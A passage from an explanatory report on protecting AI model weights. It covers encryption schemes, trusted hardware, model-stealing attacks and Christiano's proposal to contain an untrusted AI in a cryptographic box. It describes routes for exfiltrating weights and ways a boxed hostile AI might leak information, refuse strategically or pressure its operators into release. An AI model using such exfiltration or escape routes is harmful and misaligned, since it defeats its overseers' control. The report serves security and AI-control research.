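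RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, from guessed passwords and unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs, but only levels 4 and 5 are designed to withstand state-backed attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that reviews put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the reviews without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic had already said in its own risk report in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against both.

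Some intruders succeed with far fewer resources. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm. But getting into a company's systems is only one step towards copying its weights.

Ordinary encryption protects weights only in storage. To use them, a server has to decrypt them into memory, where an intruder with enough control over the server can read them. A server that computed on encrypted weights would never hold them in readable form.

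### Who holds the key

In the usual arrangement, only the user has the secret key and can decrypt the answer, while the weights stay readable on the server. Njungle and colleagues say most earlier work on encrypted neural networks used this setup. They mention that the weights could be encrypted too, but leave that out of their own work. An intruder on such a server learns nothing about the prompts but can copy the weights as easily as from any other server. Ganji (2025), in *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators*, writes that someone who can take physical measurements of the chip might use them to extract the weights.

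To protect the weights, their owner has to create the keys instead. The owner encrypts the weights once and gives the ciphertexts and evaluation keys to a host, which runs the model on unencrypted prompts. The host also sees the architecture, because it has to know which operations to carry out, but it cannot make a usable copy of the model. The answer is encrypted under the owner's key, so the owner decrypts it and passes it on.

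Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists several situations where an owner might want to hide weights from a host, such as when renting machines from a cloud company or installing a model on a customer's premises. A laboratory could also treat its own thousands of servers as untrusted and concentrate its defences on a few machines that hold the key. That is probably the best argument for encrypting weights as a safety measure, since a few machines with one simple job are much easier to guard than thousands.

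The simplest way to hide both the prompt and the weights from the host is for the user to encrypt her prompt with the owner's public key. The owner can then read the answer, and could also read the prompt if it obtained the ciphertext. Hiding the prompt from the owner too requires a multi-key scheme, in which the user and the owner each have a secret key and both keys are needed to decrypt the result. Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* points out that the designers of such a scheme must make sure that only the user can read the answer. An outside auditor could use a similar arrangement to test a secret model.

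| Arrangement | Who holds the secret key | Who can read the answer | What an intruder on the server can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted prompt, readable weights | User | User | Weights |
| Readable prompt, encrypted weights | Owner | Owner, who passes it on | Prompts |
| Both encrypted, one key | Owner | Owner, who passes it on | Neither |
| Both encrypted, two keys | User and owner, one each | User, with the owner's help | Neither |

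### What encrypted weights cost

To multiply a ciphertext by a weight it knows, the server multiplies both entries of the ciphertext by that weight. If the weight is also encrypted, the server needs four products instead of two, followed by key switching to remove the s² term. Njungle and colleagues say that key switching often accounts for most of the computation in CKKS. Leaving the prompt unencrypted hardly helps, because the first layer multiplies it by encrypted weights, so every later layer receives encrypted numbers.

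Zama, which sells FHE software, says that multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. The slowdown for a whole matrix should be smaller, because the server can add many products together and switch keys once for the sum. Without this, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, which fills 512 ciphertexts, would need 512 key switches, about ten times as many as for the 52 rotations that Yu and colleagues need when the weights are readable. Both kinds of multiplication use one level in CKKS, so encrypting the weights need not add any bootstrapping. It also doesn't affect the multiplications inside attention, where both factors are already encrypted.

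Storage grows as well. With 32,768 weights in each ciphertext, the 8 billion weights of Llama-3-8B fill about 244,000 ciphertexts. At the full modulus used by Yu and colleagues, each takes up 28.9 megabytes, so the total is

244,000 × 28.9 megabytes ≈ 7 terabytes,

compared with 16 gigabytes for the ordinary model. The owner can avoid most of this by encrypting each layer's weights at the level where the server will use them, since a multiplication cannot make use of any levels that only one of its factors has.

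| Level of the encrypted weights | Bits in the modulus | Storage for 8 billion weights | Multiple of 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full modulus | 1,763 | 7.1 terabytes | 440 |
| Level 13 | 586 | 2.3 terabytes | 147 |
| Level 1 | 94 | 0.38 terabytes | 23 |

Level 1 is the lowest that works, because each multiplication uses up a level. The owner can also halve the stored size by replacing the first half of each fresh ciphertext with a short seed. That half is random, so the server can regenerate it from the seed when needed.

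These totals look less extreme compared with those of existing encrypted systems. Even readable weights have to be converted into polynomials before the server can multiply them by a ciphertext. A ciphertext consists of two such polynomials, so encrypting the weights only doubles their size at any given level. But a server with readable weights can store the compact 16-gigabyte version and convert parts of it as needed. Encrypted at level 13, a model with a trillion weights would take up about 290 terabytes, and the server would have to go through all of it for every token if the model used all its weights each time.

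In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged homomorphic encryption too immature for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed, and based their design on trusted hardware. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes another way to protect weights while a model runs, using special buildings with strictly separated systems and one-way data links. Companies could build these with proven technology, but the drawbacks include limited connectivity and software that operators cannot readily change, so RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response. The buildings would be little help to an owner who wants to run a model on somebody else's computers.

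### The key becomes the thing to steal

If answers are encrypted under the model owner's key, a system that holds the key has to decrypt them for every user. Current systems for language models decrypt after each token, which keeps the key in constant use. The key is also small. With 65,536 coefficients that are each −1, 0 or 1, a common choice in CKKS, it fits into about 13 kilobytes. RAND counts the size of frontier models as an advantage for defenders, who can watch for terabytes of outgoing data. They would be much less likely to notice 13 kilobytes, and a thief who had both the key and the host's ciphertexts could decrypt the entire model.

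Key switching does not solve this problem. The owner could keep the secret key offline and give the host a switching key that converts answers from the owner's key to the user's. But the switching key is an encryption of the owner's secret key under the user's key, so a user who got hold of it could recover the secret key and decrypt the weights. To steal the weights, a thief would only have to break into the server and open an account.

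Threshold decryption splits the secret key among several holders so that none of them can decrypt alone. In the toy scheme from the first section, the owner could split the key, 7, into shares of 300 and 731, which add up to 1,031, or 7 on the 1,024-hour clock. Neither share alone gives any information about the key. To decrypt (800, 222), the first holder multiplies 800 by 300, which leaves a remainder of 384, and the second multiplies 800 by 731, which leaves 96. The user subtracts both results from 222 and gets −258, or 766 on the clock, which rounds to 768 and stands for 3. Nobody has reassembled the key, and if the holders send their results straight to the user, neither of them sees the answer. A key can also be split so that any three of five holders can decrypt, which lets the service continue when one is offline.

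Each holder has to disguise their result by adding a random error. Otherwise, someone who learns that 800 times a share leaves 384 can rule out all but 32 of the 1,024 possible shares, and one more decryption could settle which it is. If the errors are 20 and −9, the user gets 755 instead of 766, which still rounds to 768. In a real scheme, the added errors have to be far larger than the noise already in the ciphertext, so the modulus must be longer to leave room for them. An owner who uses CKKS needs this precaution even with an undivided key. CKKS does not round, so it would return 766 rather than 3, and anyone who knew that number and the ciphertext would have an exact equation for the secret key.

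The other overhead is communication. Four ciphertexts carry each token's scores. A holder needs only the first polynomial of each and returns one of the same size, so each token takes about 1.7 megabytes in each direction at level 0. A 300-token answer takes about a gigabyte per holder across both directions, or 1.8 gigabytes if the modulus has an extra 40 bits for the added errors.

Splitting the key also leaves the weights open to theft, because the key holders cannot see what they are decrypting. An intruder who controls the server can submit the encrypted weights as if they were answers, after adding an encryption of zero to each ciphertext so that the holders don't recognise it. Llama-3-8B's weights fill 244,000 ciphertexts, as many as the scores for 61,000 tokens, so an intruder could extract the whole model in about 200 answers of ordinary length. The usual assumption that the server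 follows the protocol is reasonable for a provider who is merely curious, but not for an intruder, who has no reason to comply.

One remedy is for the server to attach a zero-knowledge proof that each ciphertext came from the agreed computation, but this would add to an already heavy workload. Alternatively, the owner could decrypt the scores and release only the chosen token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, so getting 16 gigabytes out this way would take about 7.5 billion tokens. But the owner could then read every answer, so users would lose much of the privacy they wanted from FHE.

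### What a thief can still take

Even if the weights are perfectly encrypted, users still see the model's answers, which reveal something about the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to produce a score for every token. In Llama-3-8B, 4,096 internal numbers determine about 128,000 scores, so once an attacker has 4,096 independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of those. The attacker can count the independent lists to find the model's width, then use linear algebra to recover the matrix, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

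Carlini and colleagues extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20, and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that extracting the same matrix from GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The attack recovers only one layer, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make it harder. Encrypted inference could make it easy again, because for each token the model generates, current systems send the user's device a list of scores for every token in the vocabulary. Fourteen answers of 300 tokens would give an attacker enough lists to use the attack on Llama-3-8B.

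The greater concern now is distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. The competitor doesn't get the original weights, but the new model may acquire many of the same abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies say six Chinese companies did this on a large scale with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful for such training. Townsend's *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (2026) describes a flaw in an OpenAI process called compaction that let researchers move records of this reasoning between models. The security firm Xint said this might make distillation cheaper.

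Encrypting the weights does nothing to prevent distillation, because the attacker uses the model as any customer would. Zama accepts this and recommends limiting the number of queries. It also advises companies to keep the weights unencrypted on servers they trust and to encrypt only the user's data. A provider that cannot read prompts can still limit how many a customer sends, but it can no longer tell whether they seem designed to train a competing model.

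Insiders are harder to stop with encryption. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Splitting a key forces a thief to win over several holders, but this helps little if the same administrators can access all the holders' machines. Engineers who study or modify the model may also need unencrypted weights, and a thief needs only one forgotten copy or badly protected backup to steal them.

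The weights are also exposed during training. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even its own staff cannot read them directly. FHE is far from making that possible. Njungle and colleagues see faster batch processing as a step towards encrypted training, but they needed 8.86 seconds per image to run ResNet-20 on encrypted images in batches of 512. At that speed, one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, would take about five days. Training requires many passes, and each must also calculate how to adjust the weights. ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, and this test did not encrypt them.

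A competitor can also learn how to train a similar model instead of stealing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. Knowledge of these methods is spread across code, documents and researchers' memories, and an employee can reveal it in a conversation.

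## The case for running an untrusted AI under encryption

In the uses described so far, encryption protects data or weights from whoever runs the computer. It could also protect the rest of the world from an untrusted program. The host carries out a fixed series of operations on random-looking numbers, and nothing the encrypted program computes can alter that series.

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using fully homomorphic encryption to contain an AI that its makers do not trust. He imagines an AI that would probably do enormous damage if run without containment, but that could design a safe successor. Cutting it off from the internet and from conversation would not isolate it completely, because every computer gives off heat and radio waves that depend on what it is computing. It is hard to know what a far more intelligent system could do with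 them.

### The box, step by step

The procedure has six steps:

1. The operators generate the keys and put the secret key on a separate, well-guarded computer.
2. They encrypt the AI's code, together with whatever information about the world it needs, and give the ciphertexts to a host computer.
3. The host runs a readable interpreter on the encrypted code for a fixed time. The AI can write to an output, which is encrypted like everything else.
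4. The operators delete the AI. The host then tests, still under encryption, whether the output is the code of a safe AI. The verdict is one encrypted bit.
5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it is 0, the operators stop there.
6. If it is 1, the host runs the new AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only the message it produces.

The host can also use the verdict to block messages. Multiplying the encrypted message by the encrypted verdict leaves a safe AI's message unchanged and turns any other message into zero. But anyone with the secret key could still decrypt the original output. Christiano hoped to destroy that key and keep only a limited key that decrypts approved messages, though the necessary tools did not exist in 2010.

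Christiano later named indistinguishability obfuscation as the more natural tool. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is hard to understand. Schneier explains in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) that this version guarantees only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated forms of two programs that do the same thing. He welcomed a new construction as a theoretical advance that rests on realistic assumptions. The operators could build the secret key into an obfuscated program that runs the test and decrypts only what passes. Christiano expects this approach to be even less competitive than FHE.

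### Why the program cannot reach out

Christiano supports the proposal with a reduction, an argument that any failure of the box would also be a successful attack on the encryption. If the encryption scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly tell which of two equal-length messages a ciphertext contains. In this case, one message is the dangerous AI's code and the other is a harmless program, padded to the same length.

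Suppose that running the AI under encryption had a detectable effect, such as a faint radio signal that appeared in 60 per cent of runs with the AI and 10 per cent of runs with the harmless program. An attacker receives one of the two ciphertexts, chosen by a coin toss. She can run it without the secret key, then guess "AI" if she detects the signal and "harmless" if she doesn't. She will be right 60 per cent of the time when the ciphertext contains the AI and 90 per cent of the time when it contains the harmless program, which averages to 75 per cent. Blind guessing would be right only 50 per cent of the time, so she has broken the encryption. Therefore, if nobody can break the encryption, there is no such signal.

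The argument works for any kind of signal, including ones nobody has thought of, because the whole laboratory, with its faulty hardware and its staff, counts as part of the attacker's equipment. Commenters on the post looked for exceptions. One suggested that the AI could send Morse code by pausing its computation, but a program under FHE cannot pause, because the host performs the same sequence of operations whatever the data are. Another suggested that the AI could encrypt strings with the public key until it found one whose ciphertext spelled out a message in the host's memory. Christiano replied that the AI cannot predict its own ciphertexts, because it does not know the random numbers used to make them.

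The reduction holds only if the encryption is secure. It treats the physical world as the attacker, so the scheme has to resist any attack that physics allows, including attacks by quantum computers. The host also holds a copy of the secret key encrypted under that same key, and the argument assumes, without proof, that this is safe. Christiano accepts that he could be wrong about the mathematics or the physics. If he is right about both, the AI's intelligence makes no difference, because no AI can solve an infeasible problem. Whether lattice problems are infeasible is an open question, and AI systems are now helping to search for attacks on them.

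The reduction also doesn't cover the computer that holds the secret key. This computer encrypts and decrypts the data, so it must not leak information, even though the host can. In 1943, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory spiked whenever an American encryption machine was working. The spikes revealed the secret message, even though the machine used a one-time pad, which is mathematically unbreakable. Christiano worried that a powerful AI might find traces of the key in detailed sensor data, and suggested doing the key computations on a quantum computer. A simpler precaution would be to give the AI only data recorded before the operators generated the key.

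### What comes out of the box

The guarantee ends when somebody decrypts something, because the AI influences the decrypted content. In step 6 the operators read a whole message, so they depend entirely on the safety test.

Christiano also describes a weaker use that avoids this. The operators ask a question whose answer a simple program can check, and they decrypt the answer only if it passes. For example, they might ask for the two prime factors of a large number, with the smaller one first. Only one answer passes, so the AI can only send that answer or nothing. If a thousand answers would pass, the AI can use its choice among them to send about ten bits of its own information, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

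An untrusted AI could hide a long message in a mathematical proof, because a proof can take so many forms. The operators can avoid exposure to the message by never reading the proof. The host checks the proof under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only a single bit indicating whether it is valid. If it is, the operators know that the theorem is true, but not why. Christiano suggested a similar method for science, where the bit would indicate whether the AI had found a short program that correctly predicts a set of data.

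A 1 from a reliable checker is good evidence, but the operators learn little from a 0, because the AI may have refused to answer. One commenter thought refusing might be the AI's best strategy, since disappointed operators might try again with a similar AI and more resources.

Other commenters argued that an AI could influence people without sending anything. If the operators believe that it can create humanlike minds inside the box and torture them, they may feel pressure to release it even if it never threatens to do so. Christiano answered that this danger does not come from the box, and that running an AI this way is no worse than letting its code exist. His answer seems to overlook that the code can't create minds unless someone runs it.

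### Testing an AI from a hostile source

Releasing a new AI requires a much stronger test than checking a factorisation does. Christiano calls the test the weak point of the scheme. It has to work automatically, since nobody can read the candidate's code, and it must never pass a dangerous program. An error rate of one in a billion would be excellent for ordinary software, but the boxed AI can search for a program that the test wrongly passes, and nobody has a test that could withstand such a search.

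One commenter proposed using several tests. If each of two tests has a 50 per cent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are exploitable is 25 per cent. Another commenter replied that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent. Two tests based on the same mistaken definition of safety, for instance, would both fail.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more basic objection in the comments. He argued that the plan is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and can prove that an AI it has designed is safe, but cannot yet build a safe AI themselves, which he thought very unlikely. The proofs he had in mind start with a fairly simple program written by people with good intentions, and show that the program keeps those intentions each time it modifies itself. They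 cannot create good intentions in an AI that arrives complete from a hostile source. Proving such an AI safe would take much stronger methods, and people who had those could probably build a safe AI directly.

Christiano replied that he thought it just as unlikely that people would learn to build a safe AI before a hostile one. He added that both of them could be right, "and then we are in trouble". He also pointed out that the boxed AI could write the proof itself, and that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The hard part would then be writing a formal definition of safety. Yudkowsky denied that checking would be easier in this case, but gave up on explaining why because the explanation was too long for a comment.

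Christiano seems right on the narrow point, since a computer can check every step of a formal proof however devious its author is. But the proof shows only that the program meets the definition, and a hostile author will look for a dangerous program that meets it. One commenter tried to rescue the plan with Yudkowsky's own kind of proof, in which the AI would have to show that its candidate follows from a known safe program through a series of safe changes. The operators would then already need a safe program, which is most of what they wanted from the box. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore strong against the plan to obtain a safe AI, but it does not affect the weaker use, because checking a factorisation does not require a theory of safe AI.

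### Boxes that do not rely on hard problems

More recent proposals aim to make the box more secure. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, posted at the end of 2023, described a plan for a box whose security would not depend on some mathematical problem being hard. With perfect secrecy, a ciphertext reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The plan relied on a scheme by Min Liang that runs only on quantum computers and was supposed to make programs at most three times slower.

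About four months later, *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy*, by the same author, reported that Liang's scheme leaks data. One basic quantum operation flips a target bit if a control bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0. Under the scheme, the ciphertext changes only if the hidden data change, so the host can read the control bit by checking whether the ciphertext changed. The paper repaired the scheme for a limited set of operations called Clifford gates, but these are not enough to run every program.

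*A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI*, a July 2026 paper by the same author, switches to secure multi-party computation (MPC). It uses a method from the 1980s that splits every number in the program among at least three computers. To split the secret number 3, the owner picks a random line whose value at x = 0 is 3, such as 3 + 5x, and gives the three computers its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 13 and 18. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, say 1,009, and the slope can be any number below that. A computer that holds only the 8 learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one line whose value at x = 1 is 8. Any two computers together could work out the line and the secret.

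To share the number 4, the owner might use the line 4 + 2x, which gives the computers 6, 8 and 10. They can then calculate with the two secrets:

| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 8 | 13 | 18 | 3 |
| Second secret | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Sum | 14 | 21 | 28 | 7 |
| Product | 48 | 104 | 180 | 12 |

Each computer adds or multiplies its own two numbers. The sums again lie on a line, but the products lie on a parabola. Three points are just enough to determine a parabola, and its value at zero is 3 × 48 − 3 × 104 + 180 = 12. Multiplying again would produce a curve that needs more points, so the computers first exchange masked numbers that let them replace the parabola with a line. They can do this for many multiplications at once, as long as none depends on another's result.

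The containment argument is the same as before, except that it doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve, so a new attack on lattice problems would not weaken it. Each computer handles only random numbers, so the AI cannot affect any one of them in a way that depends on what it is computing.

However, the guarantee covers each computer only on its own. Any two computers together contain the whole program, so the operators must not pool their numbers, and no physical signal may carry those numbers from one machine to another. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* cites hidden channels confirmed at distances of up to 87.5 metres and recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, with shielding and no other network connections. A kilometre of separation adds about 3.3 microseconds to every exchange.

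The author tested the method on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and that can, in principle, run any program. Each step of a large pattern took about a second, three times as long as without protection. But the three "computers" were lists inside a single Python program, so the test left out network traffic, which can be heavy for language models, as it was in the FESC system of Zhu and colleagues. The factor of three is therefore weak evidence of how much slower a large model would run across three separate sites. MPC also doesn't help with the problem of testing the output.

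### The argument from cost

*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI*, an August 2024 essay since retitled *FHE Can't Save Us*, accepts that boxing could work in theory but argues that nobody will pay for it. It considers a more ambitious box than Christiano's, in which developers train and test the AI under encryption as well as run it. It estimates that FHE multiplies computation by between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

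In an appendix, the essay also gives a formula for how the cost grows, even with the best bootstrapping:

cost ∝ λ⁴ × 2ᴸ

Here λ is the security parameter, typically about 128, and L is the depth of the computation, the number of operations that must be done one after another. If this were right, each extra step would double the computation required, and no hardware could run a deep neural network under encryption.

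In any scheme that uses bootstrapping, the total computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations, not exponentially. This is because the computation needed to refresh a ciphertext depends on the security settings and not on how many operations came before. A network with twice as many layers of the same size therefore needs about twice as much computation. In the simplest schemes without bootstrapping, the length of the noise grows exponentially with depth.

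Existing systems confirm this. Softmax alone takes about 13 successive multiplications in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, or 416 in total. 2⁴¹⁶ has 126 digits, yet Themis runs this model under FHE. The formula also contradicts the essay's own estimate, because 128⁴ alone is about 268 million.

The estimate of 1,000 to 1,000,000 does not depend on the formula, and it overlaps with the two to five orders of magnitude that other researchers give. In 2010, Christiano guessed that ordinary programs would run a couple of billion times slower, and thought that research might reduce this to about 100. He imagined giving the AI a couple of hours to work. On the same hardware, two hours of ordinary computation would take:

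| Slowdown | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8 days |
| 1,000 | 12 weeks |
| 100,000 | 23 years |
| 1,000,000 | 228 years |
| 2,000,000,000 | 456,000 years |

The slowdown also depends on the kind of program. Every memory lookup under FHE has to process the whole memory, and one commenter calculated that with 500 megabytes of memory, this alone could make a program 500 million times slower. Neural networks mostly avoid the problem because they do the same arithmetic in the same order whatever the input, but an AI that writes and runs its own software under encryption would still face it.

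The essay's conclusion holds for training. At a thousandfold overhead, the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would become $78 billion. For running a finished model, cost is a serious obstacle but not a fundamental one, because the overhead is a constant factor that engineers can reduce, not an exponential they could never overcome. According to the essay itself, several breakthroughs might bring the overhead down to between 10 and 100 times. Its claim that FHE is not yet commercially viable for any application does not account for Apple's use of FHE for lookups on iPhones.

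The essay's second argument is that companies have little incentive to adopt a box that restricts access to their AI, because they build AI to sell access to it. Even a tenfold overhead would require ten times their current computing budget. This argument is convincing for commercial products but less so for a single important question, where a government might be willing to wait twelve weeks for a reliable yes.

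But that government could more cheaply run the AI on an ordinary computer that is shielded and disconnected, releases one bit, and then erases its memory. Some of Christiano's commenters preferred this because a simpler system has fewer places for mistakes. FHE adds protection against physical channels that nobody foresaw, which might matter for a superintelligence. With today's models, the danger comes mainly from the answers they give and the actions people let them take, and any useful box has to let some of those through. Christiano has since written that the cryptography still seems fine to him, but that he no longer endorses the proposal or finds it interesting.

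### Who decides what to open

The third argument in *The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* is that a successful box would concentrate power, which is perhaps as dangerous as a misaligned AI, even if the people in charge mean well. Whoever holds the key and runs the test decides whether and when a superintelligence enters the world, and who benefits from it.

This conclusion still holds regardless of how much computation FHE requires. It also applies to ordinary containment, since a company that keeps a powerful model on its own guarded servers has the same kind of control over it. Encryption makes that control more complete, because a leaked or stolen copy is useless without the key.

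As a remedy, the essay proposes threshold decryption, with the key divided among parties such as representatives of different countries. It also proposes running the whole computation under MPC, which by its estimate would add a further factor of 100 or more in overhead. But the parties can share control of the box without that overhead if one host runs the AI under FHE and they split only the secret key. To decrypt a single verdict, each key holder does one small calculation and sends a message of less than a megabyte.

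As with encrypted weights, the holders cannot see what a ciphertext contains before they decrypt it, so they have to make sure it holds the verdict and not part of the AI's own output. Evaluation normally involves no new randomness, so a holder who starts from the same encrypted AI can repeat the computation and compare the final ciphertexts bit by bit. This needs no secret key, but each holder who checks has to run the whole AI under FHE again.

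## The case for trusted hardware instead

FHE keeps data secret but requires an enormous amount of extra computation. Trusted hardware provides much of the same secrecy at close to ordinary speed, because the chip decrypts the data and computes on it normally in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot read.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three parties who do not trust one another. The model owner wants to hide the weights from the other two. The data owner, usually the user, wants to hide prompts and answers. The service provider runs the machines and wants to assure the other two that it cannot see the weights or the user's data. Ordinary inference needs the weights and the prompt in readable form in the same place. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged FHE too immature to remove that need, so they moved inference into trusted hardware and called the result confidential inference.

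### One request through a trusted chip

Before any user connects, the parties agree on a small program that loads a model and runs it. Its source code is open to all of them, so each can check that it does not copy prompts or weights anywhere. If one party compiled the program alone, it could secretly change it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that everyone compile the same code and compare the results. The parties then compute a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character.

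A request then goes through six steps:

1. The server starts, and its security hardware hashes each piece of software as it loads. The resulting fingerprint is called a measurement.
2. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys in protected memory. The hardware signs a document that contains the measurement and the new public key. This document is the attestation, and its signature traces back to the manufacturer.
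3. A key server, which holds the key to the encrypted weights, checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved fingerprint. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it. The host passes the message on but cannot read it.
4. The user's device makes the same check and encrypts the prompt so that only the loader can read it.
5. The loader decrypts the weights and the prompt and runs the model.
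6. It encrypts the answer and returns it to the user.

If the service provider had changed one line of the loader, the measurement would differ and the altered program would not receive the key.

Most of the computation happens on a graphics processor (GPU), so the protection must cover it too. Recent Nvidia GPUs produce their own attestations, and the system encrypts all data sent between the main processor and the GPU. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the GPU's own memory is not encrypted. A hardware firewall blocks outside access to it instead, which is why computation inside the GPU hardly slows down.

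If the key server runs in the model owner's cloud account, a thief who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy and give himself the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels require the key to stay inside trusted hardware, a design that is harder to build.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design the company was exploring for its own use. Because not all AI chips fully support confidential computing, the design puts a small trusted loader in a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). The loader runs only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a secure server has signed, so the rest of the inference software can change often without putting secret data at risk. But Anthropic relies on its cloud providers for physical security and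 for the security of the software that separates the virtual machines. It described the work as early research and did not promise a product.

### What the user gets besides speed

With attestation, the user knows which program is handling her prompt, and the program can check which weights it has loaded. FHE alone gives no such assurance.

Trusted hardware also avoids several complications of FHE because the chip runs an ordinary program. That program can choose each token itself, send back a whole answer, and run a safety check on a prompt that no employee sees. Users don't have to upload evaluation keys, and one chip can hide the prompt from the model's owner and the weights from the user.

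Trusted hardware also takes little work to adopt. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. Current chips can protect a whole virtual machine, so existing applications can run inside it with few changes.

### How much speed it loses

Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on Nvidia's B300 at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed. The delays come from moving data and commands between the main processor and the GPU. The transfer speed for a single program fell from about 55 gigabytes per second to 11.

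Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing added at least 12 microseconds to each command sent to a B200. Their test program, which imitates one step of text generation, issues 181 commands. The step took 6.4 milliseconds with protection on and 2.6 with it off. When they recorded all the commands in advance and submitted them as one, the step took 2.59 milliseconds with protection and 2.50 without.

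Measurements on real models vary with the software in the same way:

| GPU | Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Language models, 2025 study | 4–8% |
| H100 on Google Cloud | Models with 7 and 30 billion weights | 15–17.5% |
| B300 | Several models and settings | 13–27% |
| B200 | Standard software, unfavourable settings | 30–40% |
| B200 | Well-configured software | 1–3% |

The lower H100 figures come from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which also found that the loss shrank as the GPU processed more text at once. The higher ones come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). That paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because it divides the difference by the slower speed. Users also waited 22 to 28 per cent longer for the first token.

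The best results deserve some caution because Asad and Grunseid, like Yin and Wang, work for a company that sells confidential computing. The losses may also grow as GPUs get faster, because faster GPUs spend a larger share of their time waiting for transfers. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 per cent on a slower chip and about 26 per cent on the B300. However, they recovered more than half of one of these losses by changing a single setting.

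Even a 40 per cent loss would require less than twice as many chips, while FHE multiplies the computation by at least a hundred. Asad and Grunseid tested models with up to 397 billion weights, and their figure of 1.5 per cent is for a model with 229 billion running on four GPUs. Training is also feasible. They measured a loss of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight GPUs. With that loss, the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4 would rise to less than $90 million.

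### Services that use it

Apple uses FHE for small database lookups, but it runs large models on trusted hardware in a service called Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for a phone. The service opened in 2024 on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the machines there, which combine Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip.

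Apple promises that the servers keep no user data after answering, that technical measures and not just policy enforce the guarantees, that administrators have no special way into a running server, and that an attacker cannot single out one user's requests. It also promises that outsiders can check all this, because it publishes every program the servers run and gives security researchers tools and access to live machines in a research mode. Ordinary users cannot do this checking themselves, but their devices will not send data to software that Apple has not approved. If Apple approved a version that broke these promises, it would have to publish the evidence. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections on Google's machines over the summer of 2026.

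Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a similar service from a language model developer. Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted runs models in confidential virtual machines, and customers can check an attestation before they send any data. Intel's verification service, which is independent of Cohere, examines the attestation evidence, but if the machine has an Intel processor, Intel is vouching for its own chip.

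Meta has a comparable system, Private Processing, for WhatsApp. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* estimates about a 70 per cent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such systems by mid-2027. It also argues for doing so on security grounds, because if the weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to defeat the same defences that protect users' prompts.

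### Attacks with physical access

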